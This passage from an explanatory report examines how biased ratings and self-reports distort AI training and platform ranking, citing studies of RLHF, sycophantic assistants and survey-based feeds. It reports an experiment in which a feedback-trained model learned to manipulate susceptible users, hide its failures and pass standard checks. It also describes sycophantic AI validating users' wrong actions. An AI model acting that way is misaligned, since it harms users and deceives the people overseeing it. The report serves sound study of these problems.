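### How accurate the assumptions have to be

The assumptions will never be perfect, but in the example of the two policies they don't need to be. Suppose the engineers think users of policy B overstate their happiness by 0.30, when the true figure is 0.57. They subtract 0.30 from 4.47, get 4.17, and correctly prefer A. Any correction above 0.27 is enough. But if the users of B were honest, the same correction would make the engineers reject the better policy.

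Large biases can be harmless if the engineers know the rule behind them. If everyone shades a third of the way towards 8, then

h = (3r − 8) / 2

and a report of 4 means a true 2. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds something similar when a robot infers people's goals from simulated behaviour. Irrationality sometimes made the goals easier to infer, as long as the robot knew what kind of irrationality it was. Wrongly assuming that people were roughly rational did much more damage than the irrationality itself.

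Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look at how errors in the assumptions carry over to the conclusions. They show that an arbitrarily small error in a model of human behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. But to get this result they have to change the person's behaviour at exactly the observed actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a smoother model, they prove that

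expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

where c is larger when the probability of people's actions depends more sharply on their goals. Improving the model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

The main condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, although they give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. Wellbeing reports might break a similar condition. If a man reports 4 when he feels like a 4, but 4.5 when something shameful brings him down to a 3, his report rises as his life gets worse. A learning system that makes a small mistake about when he feels ashamed could then make a large mistake about how he feels overall.

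The theorem also assumes that the right model of the person would reveal the right goal, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. By the theorem, nearly correct assumptions can be good enough, but the data still can't show whether they are nearly correct.

A learning system can misread what people want if it is wrong about which options they considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone buy an expensive packet of peanuts and wrongly includes a cheaper packet with more peanuts among the options they saw. In the most extreme case of this kind, the robot treats a person's choice as the worst one available and learns the opposite of what they want. A milder version of this error could occur with satisfaction ratings. A user may give an assistant's medical advice 9 out of 10 because she doesn't know that better advice exists, while the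 engineers assume that she compared it with the best possible answer.

Correcting the answers has a different risk, which is overriding people who answered truthfully. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that adjusting for biases in people's feedback improved reward learning even when the biases were detected imperfectly, but it also warns of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback. If a system treats reports of happiness as signs that people are hiding something, contented people can't correct it by saying they're happy.

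### What comparisons remove and what they leave

Asking people to choose between two replies, instead of rating each one, removes differences in how they use the rating scale. A strict user might rate two replies 4 and 5 while a generous one rates them 8 and 9, but both will choose the second. The choice doesn't depend on how each person turns judgements into numbers, as long as the reply they think is better gets the higher number.

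Comparisons also hide how much people care. If nine users find reply A slightly better and one finds it humiliating, A wins nine to one. Engineers can recover some information about strength of preference from how consistently each person chooses, because people waver more when two replies seem nearly equal. But someone may also waver because they are tired or don't understand the question.

Politeness doesn't affect a choice between two replies if it would raise both ratings equally, but norms about what one should prefer can still distort the choice. Suppose a woman asks whether to lend money to her brother, and gets one reply that praises her generosity and another that says he won't pay it back. She would be better off with the second, but she thinks a good sister should prefer the first, so she chooses that one.

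Training can make a slight preference of this kind much stronger. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. By the formula for fitting a reward model, the flattering reply gets a lead of 0.2. In a common form of RLHF, training then changes the odds between the two replies as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(k × lead)

Here a larger k means that engineers let the assistant move further from its original behaviour. If the assistant originally gave each of the two replies half the time and k is 10, it will end up giving the flattering reply 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. If raters favour replies that affirm their views, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and optimisation can then amplify that existing bias.

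People may also judge behaviour by how good the decisions were, given the situation, rather than by outcomes alone, as Knox and colleagues argue. In their example, two stretches of behaviour have equally good outcomes, but only one takes the best available route, and they expect most people to prefer it. Similarly, a user might prefer an assistant that did all it could with a hopeless problem to one that bungled an easy one, even if both left people equally well off.

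Sometimes there may be no stable preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher. In their analysis of two sets of ratings of AI outputs, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a lot, but this result doesn't show which majority was right.

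Consistency is also a poor test for reporting bias. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the designers meant something else. Someone who has hidden their unhappiness for 20 years will pass too. A check might even remove the wrong people, such as a woman who usually hides her unhappiness but sometimes admits it.

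Forcing people to choose between replies can add errors. In simplified simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that letting people say they were undecided avoided some of these errors and made learning much faster. But this option may not help when people know which reply they ought to prefer, because they may not feel undecided.

### When a biased signal is good enough

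These distortions don't prove that companies should stop asking people how they are. Companies have to train their systems on something, and self-reports are at least about happiness and satisfaction. Clicks and viewing time have biases too. Under Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever because they discount each bad experience with it. A system that treated the user's repeated choices as a sign of satisfaction would keep recommending that option.

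A biased signal can be very useful. Suppose engineers try 100 policies whose true effects on wellbeing follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If they could choose by true wellbeing, they could expect the best policy to be about 2.5 above average. If they choose by reports that correlate 0.9 with true wellbeing, they can expect about 2.25. If they rejected the reports as biased and chose by viewing time, which correlates 0.5, they could expect only about 1.25.

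That calculation assumes the bias is unrelated to true wellbeing and follows a bell curve. If one of the 100 policies instead lowers wellbeing by 1 and raises the bias by 5, perhaps by making people ashamed to complain, the overall correlation falls only from 0.9 to about 0.8, so the reports still look excellent. But the harmful policy will almost certainly win, because it scores 4 and the best of the others typically scores about 2.8. The more policies the engineers try, the more likely they are to include one like this.

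Self-reports are most trustworthy when the options being compared differ more in how they affect wellbeing than in how much they bias the answers. A company that chooses between a reliable assistant and one that constantly gives wrong answers can probably believe its users. It should be more careful when one option causes something people are ashamed of, or when the reported difference is only a few hundredths of a point.

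It also matters whether the system can affect the bias or who answers. When a company uses a survey once to choose between two finished products, neither product can change in response to the survey. A system that learns from millions of ratings has many chances to find whatever raises them, so a bias that was harmless in the company's survey could become serious in training.

Whether survey answers are more accurate than other signals also depends on the decision. If a policy leads to breakups, people may hide their sadness in a survey but stop using the product, and the drop in use would be the better signal. If the policy makes people compulsively check their phones, use will go up, and even distorted survey answers may be more accurate than usage data. Engineers can use both and investigate when they disagree, but agreement is reassuring only if the two don't share a bias.

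*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with what they rewarded in AI responses. The priorities matched the general qualities that people rewarded, and requests about length matched how much weight people gave to length. But with only a few ratings from each person, knowing about the individual barely improved predictions of which responses they would prefer. A company could reasonably use such answers to decide what its assistant should generally be like, but it would learn very little from them about what a particular user needs.

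## Controlled studies of AI systems that learn from or predict people's ratings

The assistants in the previous examples were invented, but experiments can test whether the assistants people approve of are the ones that benefit them. Researchers can train a system on approval, or give people a system they tend to like, and then measure something the ratings leave out.

### Training on simulated approval

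Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early experiment on AI systems that learn from ratings. They started with a small chat model that behaved well in almost every situation they tested, then repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, in settings such as therapy-like chats, travel bookings and questions about politics.

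Approval rose during training, but so did harmful behaviour, often within a few rounds. The model learned to support bad decisions that users were drawn to, and to hide its failures when users couldn't see them.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded this behaviour. For the therapy-like chats, Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic mix, in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from hints about their background, and it treated everyone else properly. A company that read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original.

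Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led the model to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

The researchers assumed the bias in these ratings by deciding which simulated users would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings does to a model, but not how many real people would give them. The model was also very small by 2026 standards. The worry became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and several groups have since run trials with real people. In those trials, the researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves instead of training it on the participants' ratings, so the trials test whether the behaviour people like is good for them, but not whether training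 would produce it.

### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the forum's readers had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

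The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7. The last two rows come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

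| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The other experiment with imagined conflicts gave similar results for the first two measures, whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

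People therefore gave better ratings to the AI that left them less willing to apologise, and a reward model fitted to those ratings would learn to score flattery higher. But the critical AI in the chat experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The experiment doesn't show that flattery made people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been.

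Politeness towards the AI would probably raise the quality ratings in both groups, so it wouldn't explain why people preferred flattery. The answers about repairing the relationship are more vulnerable to bias. Most people know that a decent person offers to apologise, so someone who doesn't intend to may be embarrassed to admit it until an AI assures him that he did nothing wrong. Flattery would then lower his reported willingness without changing what he does. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect was larger when people answered on behalf of an imagined person and had less reason to be embarrassed. But Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the exchange and didn't follow up to see who apologised.

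In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with a better comparison. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

After their conversations, users of the flattering AI felt better and more understood than users of the neutral AI, and found the conversations more helpful. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or about 0.20 standard deviations). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

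The result for social satisfaction needs replication because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. They found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or how well understood they felt by others. They attribute the change in satisfaction to the flattering AI raising the standard by which people judged their friends and family. Users of the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but for users of the flattering AI the gap was only 0.13 points.

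If that's right, people may really be less satisfied, or they may just be using the scale differently. After talking to an AI that always takes her side, someone may enjoy her friends' company less because they sometimes disagree with her, even if they are as kind as ever. Or she may enjoy it as much as before but rate it a 5 instead of a 6. In the second case, the effect would disappear if people kept using the scale the same way.

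In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether flattery turns people against those they are in conflict with. One conversation with the flattering AI didn't make participants blame the other person more than one with the neutral AI did. This gives some reason to suspect that the critical AI accounts for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies asked different questions.

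### Following advice without feeling better

People may benefit from advice even if they like it for the wrong reasons. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

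Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations had also produced some suggestions. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and wellbeing into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, both groups were roughly back where they had begun, and the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The trial shows that advice did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies, but it had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether either had an effect.

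Asking people whether the advice had helped would have made it look more helpful. Those who said they had followed it rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who said they hadn't, and their wellbeing scores had improved more. But both patterns were just as strong in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may report both following advice and feeling better because they think the study expects it. They also say that social desirability or faulty memory may have distorted the answers about following advice. If people feel they ought to act on health advice but not on a suggestion about watercolours, the true gap between the groups in following advice would be smaller than 16 percentage points.

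Reporting bias could also hide a benefit. Suppose the advice raised people's true wellbeing by 0.1, but talking about their problems made them more willing to admit those problems, which lowered the upward bias in their answers by 0.1. The reports would show no difference. The opposite could also happen if people who received advice felt obliged to say that things had improved. The finding of no lasting benefit therefore depends on the assumption that the conversation didn't change how people report their wellbeing.

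### Four weeks with a friendly AI

A single conversation may be too short to affect anyone's life much. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of the AI, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if they cared about the relationship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

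The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first six measures use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
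| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

The emotional health score combined questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score combined questions about loneliness and connections with others. Both estimates are fairly precise. The data are hard to reconcile with an effect on reported emotional health larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

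People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies typically train on ratings of single conversations, which here would have made the advantage look almost three times as large as it was after a month. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to like the AI less while becoming more attached to it.

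People may be embarrassed to admit that they'll miss a chatbot, so the researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 versus 35.9), which suggests that the answers about sadness were informative. But on average, people were about equally likely to say goodbye to warm and cold versions. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version and was also raised for the coldest, so the behaviour only partly confirms that warmth causes attachment. Some of the 6-point difference in sadness could also come from people becoming more willing to admit sadness, if using a warm AI makes attachment to a machine seem more normal.

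People who discussed personal matters with the AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health scores than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may have done harm, or people may have missed a benefit that the politics group got, since that group seemed to do better than people who had talked to the AI only once. A month of talking about their feelings may also have made people more honest about symptoms of depression. A change in honesty less than half as large as the adjusted telephone gap in the British survey would produce the whole difference.

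In a shorter trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The AI had access to some people's earlier conversations or answers to a long survey, but had no information about the others. Repeated use mattered more than personalisation to how competent, useful and close to them people found the AI. Without the group that used the impersonal version, the researchers might have attributed the effect of repeated use to personalisation. But everyone also answered the same questions each day, so getting used to the questionnaire may explain some of the apparent effect of using the AI.

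*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for a focus on immediate preferences that neglects longer-term consequences. Training on immediate preferences assumes that they are a good guide to what will benefit people. The trials give reasons to doubt this assumption, but long-term reports are hard to train on. If someone's life satisfaction drops after a month of use, the report doesn't show which of 200 exchanges caused the drop, or whether any did. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty and still calls for companies to offer a mode trained for long-term outcomes.

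### Predicting satisfaction instead of asking

A company or government might use a language model to estimate how satisfied people are if surveys are slow and expensive. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on World Values Survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's answer to the life satisfaction question from facts such as their income, health, education and country.

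The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regressions, which add up a fixed contribution from each fact, were off by 1.37. The regressions probably did better partly because the researchers had fitted them to other answers from the same survey. But the language models also consistently gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and most of them gave too much to education. The researchers suggest that the models rely on how people write about a good life, and people often write about education as a mark of success.

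The largest errors were for people who rated their satisfaction 4 or lower. This is partly unavoidable, because any method given only a few facts about someone will tend to predict a rating near the average, and the regressions had the same problem. The models also understated differences between countries, which is harder to excuse because they were given each person's country. After adjustment for personal circumstances, the countries' actual averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported unusually high satisfaction for their circumstances, but the models predicted almost none of this. They also missed most of the unusually low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

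To test whether the models were relying on similar wording, the researchers gave them fabricated papers that linked invented traits, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, to life satisfaction. They then asked about people whose descriptions fell between those two traits. For three of the four models, the predictions shifted gradually as the wording moved from one trait to the other, even though the papers contained nothing about the cases in between. Giving a model real findings from poorly represented countries improved its predictions for those countries but didn't close the gap.

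A prediction can't remove the bias in the answers it imitates. If e is the model's own error, then

prediction = r + e = h + b + e

Suppose a woman's true wellbeing is 2 but she reports 4. If most people report about 7 and the model guesses halfway between her answer and theirs, it will predict 5.5. Her answer already overstated her wellbeing by 2 points, and the model adds another 1.5. Someone using the predictions to decide where help is needed would be even more likely to overlook her.

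The four models are old, and newer ones may have a smaller e. But the test compares predictions with reported satisfaction, so a perfect score would mean only that the model had learned h + b. A model that predicted true wellbeing would be scored as wrong for every person who had misreported. A survey can also detect something new, such as harm from a product that didn't exist when the model was trained. The model can only estimate such harm from older patterns.

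### Separating stigma from other causes

In the trials with real people, random assignment removes any bias that is the same in every group, but not a bias that the AI itself changes. The trials weren't designed to find such a bias, because they varied how the AI behaved but not who would hear the answers.

To find out how much stigma matters, researchers could assign people to a flattering or a neutral AI, then have half of each group answer an interviewer and the other half fill in a private form. If people play down their dissatisfaction in front of an interviewer, flattery might seem to lower social satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations in interviews but by 0.20 on the form. An experiment would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference between the two effects, roughly nine times as many as in the three-week trial of flattering AI.

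## Deployed platforms and assistants that learned from user surveys and ratings

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have surveyed their users for years, mostly to decide what to show them next. Their experience shows what happens when survey answers shape a real product, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from leaked documents.

### How an answer enters the ranking

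In 2019 Facebook began asking some users whether a post was "worth your time". It also asked people to list their closest friends (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). Engineers then looked for patterns in the answers, and found that close friends often appeared in the same photos or kept commenting on the same posts. Facebook used such patterns to guess whose posts each user would most want to see, including users who had never taken the survey.

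A platform can't ask about every post, so a model predicts the missing answers, much as a reward model predicts ratings. The prediction then becomes one term in the score that decides the order of posts. In a very simplified version,

score = chance of a click + w × chance that the user would call the post worth their time

Here w is the weight that engineers give to the survey. Suppose a user might see either a gossip item or a report on housing:

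| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of "worth my time" | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Housing report | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The report comes first only if w is above about 0.67. So a company can truthfully say it uses surveys even if it gives them too little weight to change much.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. One platform's predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would still get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average, which could be a worthwhile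 improvement over billions of posts.

YouTube first based its recommendations on clicks, then added viewing time in 2012 because people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. The change immediately cut views by 20%, according to YouTube's post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. But people also spend time on videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars, and a model predicts the missing ratings.

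The cut-off can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose a viewer thinks a 40-minute lecture deserves three stars, but gives it four because she feels she ought to appreciate lectures. The lecture then counts as 40 minutes of valued watchtime instead of none, while a three-minute song that she truthfully gives five stars adds only three minutes. The cut-off also makes differences in how people use the scale matter more, because a strict viewer who never gives more than three stars has no valued watchtime.

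### People who don't answer

Most people ignore these surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta dealt with this on a large social media platform. They showed the survey after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. They gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely respond, based on age, region, how long they had used the platform and how active they were.

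Suppose the platform surveys 100 light users and 100 heavy users. Only 10 light users answer, giving an average rating of 2 out of 5, while 40 heavy users answer, giving an average of 4. The raw average is 3.6. If each light user's answer counts four times as much as a heavy user's, the average falls to 3.0, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their groups.

But the light users who dislike the platform most may also be the least likely to answer, like the unhappy users in the earlier example who close an app before the survey appears. In that case, 3.0 is still too high. Bakhshi and colleagues report that weighting made the groups similar on every variable they included, but that doesn't show that people who ignored the survey liked the videos as much as similar people who answered.

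YouTube tests its model by withholding some survey answers from training and checking whether the model can predict them. This is a sensible way to catch ordinary prediction errors, but the answers come only from people who were willing to respond, while YouTube applies the model to everyone, including those who weren't.

Surveys are harder for a few determined users to dominate than likes and other voluntary feedback, if the platform chooses at random whom to ask. A small share of users produces most of the likes, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that people can use reports and other controls strategically to influence what others see.

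### When clicks and answers disagree

The main argument for surveys is that they capture people's considered judgement rather than the impulses that clicks reveal. A man may watch videos until 2 a.m. and wish the next morning that he had gone to bed. A system that learns only from his viewing will offer him more videos the next night. If it also asks whether the videos were worth his time, it may learn that they weren't. Gupta (2021) makes a similar case for Facebook in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, arguing that surveys add something because people mostly answer them when they aren't reacting to a post.

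Some evidence suggests that engagement conflicts with what users say about content. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, the posts that reached the most people were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

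But people's answers may not reflect their considered judgements. They may say that they value news and dislike gossip because they think they should. Suppose a user clicks on gossip every day and always says in surveys that it wasn't worth his time. He may regret it, or he may enjoy it and be embarrassed to say so, and his clicks and answers are the same either way. Showing him less gossip helps him if he regrets it, but takes away something he likes if he enjoys it.

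Using a model to predict survey answers doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. The effects of passing moods mostly average out. But if many people overrate serious news because they feel they ought to value it, the model can easily learn that pattern, since it can detect which posts are serious news. It will then rank those posts higher even for people who have never answered a survey.

This bias may be weaker on platforms, where people answer on their own phones with no interviewer to impress, but they can still flatter themselves. Some questions invite this more than others. In 2021 Facebook was testing whether people found posts "inspirational", and Gupta's examples include a quote about community that might lead someone to volunteer. Someone could say the quote inspired them and then not volunteer.

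Some survey answers don't fit the idea that people just claim to like worthy things. In a 2022 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Twitter users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like those in their timelines. Their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. You would expect the opposite if they had felt strong pressure to seem interested in politics, although many people may see political tweets as quarrels rather than as news. YouTube says people may also report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It doesn't want to recommend these videos however highly viewers rate them, so human evaluators assess them and their judgement overrules the surveys.

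Platforms have noticed that users may avoid giving embarrassing answers. Several people at the workshop had found large differences between asking whether a post made the respondent angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second to avoid some kinds of bias. But the honest answers to the two questions can also differ, because a calm person can correctly predict that a post will infuriate others. Similarly, someone can enjoy a cruel joke and sincerely think it's bad for the world.

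Politeness or low standards can also inflate ratings. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and thought "worth your time" was too easy a test to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the favourable answers but gives disappointed users only one option.

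### Which question the company chooses

Companies try many wordings and keep the ones that suit their purposes. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees claimed the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. They add that a company can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Users may answer honestly, but the company has chosen the question for the answers it produces.

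Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025:

| Question about a video | Answers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | A judgement of the video |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | How well it fits the user's tastes |
| How likely are you to return to the platform for more like it? | 63,708 | A prediction of the user's own behaviour |

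They recommend the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. That makes it useful to the company, but not necessarily the best measure of whether a video was good for anyone. A man who watches clips until 2 a.m. could truthfully answer that he is very likely to return and that the clips weren't worth his time.

The researchers interviewed eight people to check that users understood the question, and seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two. They report correlations of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests, so the answers overlap but aren't interchangeable. However, the confidence intervals printed beside these correlations don't contain them, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. Intending to return was more closely related to interest than to being worth the time for videos about celebrities, technology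 and fashion, but more closely related to being worth the time for learning and do-it-yourself videos.

*Retentive Relevance* claims in its first version to capture long-term value. The later version makes a narrower claim, describing a 14-day experiment and effects on "short-horizon retention", meaning whether people come back soon.

### What the companies report now

Both companies still say they use surveys. In its explanation of its ranking system, Meta says answers about whether a post was "worth your time" help predict what else people will find worthwhile. On its help page, YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among its primary signals but adds that homepage recommendations rely mainly on what people have watched. In 2025 a YouTube director again stressed viewer satisfaction alongside viewing time, according to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025*.

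The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, disputes this. It argues that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. YouTube's post and help page list the signals but not their weights, so they can't settle the disagreement.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which covers Facebook's short videos, has the most detailed recent figures. Each day Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them. The model's inputs are the main recommendation system's existing predictions, such as whether someone will like or share a video, and other information.

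Meta compared the new model with the rules it had used before to guess people's interests:

| Measure | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that agreed with the survey | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos predicted to match that people said did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that the system identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

According to viewers, more than half of the videos that the old rules picked as good matches were not good matches. Even with the new model, this was true of more than a third of the picks.

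In a test with over 10 million users, adding the predictions to the ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and lowered low ratings by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept using the service, but doesn't say how many more.

These are large effects for a ranking change, and they suggest that clicks alone had left out something useful. But Meta trained the system to raise survey ratings and then judged it by those ratings. If people say they are interested in cookery videos because they would like to be someone who cooks, a system that shows them more of these videos will get better ratings whether or not they enjoy them. The rise in engagement is some evidence against this, since people don't normally like and share videos that bore them, but it doesn't show that the extra time was good for them. Meta says it still wants to reduce bias in how it samples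 and delivers the survey.

### From better ratings to better lives

Facebook's surveys about posts mostly measure reactions to those posts, but some of its other experiments asked about satisfaction with the service or with life. Van der Maden and colleagues note that Zuckerberg said publicly in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI. That year, Facebook changed its ranking to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions, and surveyed 100,000 people about the effects. The survey compared people who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that general wellbeing didn't differ between the two groups.

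If the two groups were equally large, the survey could reliably have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations, or about 0.03 points on a 0-to-10 scale given the spread of life satisfaction in the British data. The average effect on reported wellbeing was therefore probably tiny. If one group was much smaller than the other, as is common when a company withholds a new feature, the survey could have missed a somewhat larger effect.

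Even reported satisfaction with Facebook was hard to change. In one test, 0.5% more people chose the highest satisfaction rating under the new ranking. Other measures of satisfaction with the feed showed barely significant changes or none. An internal document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms don't affect wellbeing. A change that has no effect on most people could hurt a few badly. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder. An experiment that changes one person's feed also can't show what happens when everyone's feed changes, because their friends' feeds stay the same.

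Narrower goals have worked better. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, people saw 12% less misinformation during a 15-day test. Survey-based ranking improved the accuracy of what people saw, but the result doesn't show that they felt any better.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

AI assistants collect ratings too. OpenAI released the ChatGPT update mentioned earlier, a new version of GPT-4o, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, or too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

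OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data, among other things.

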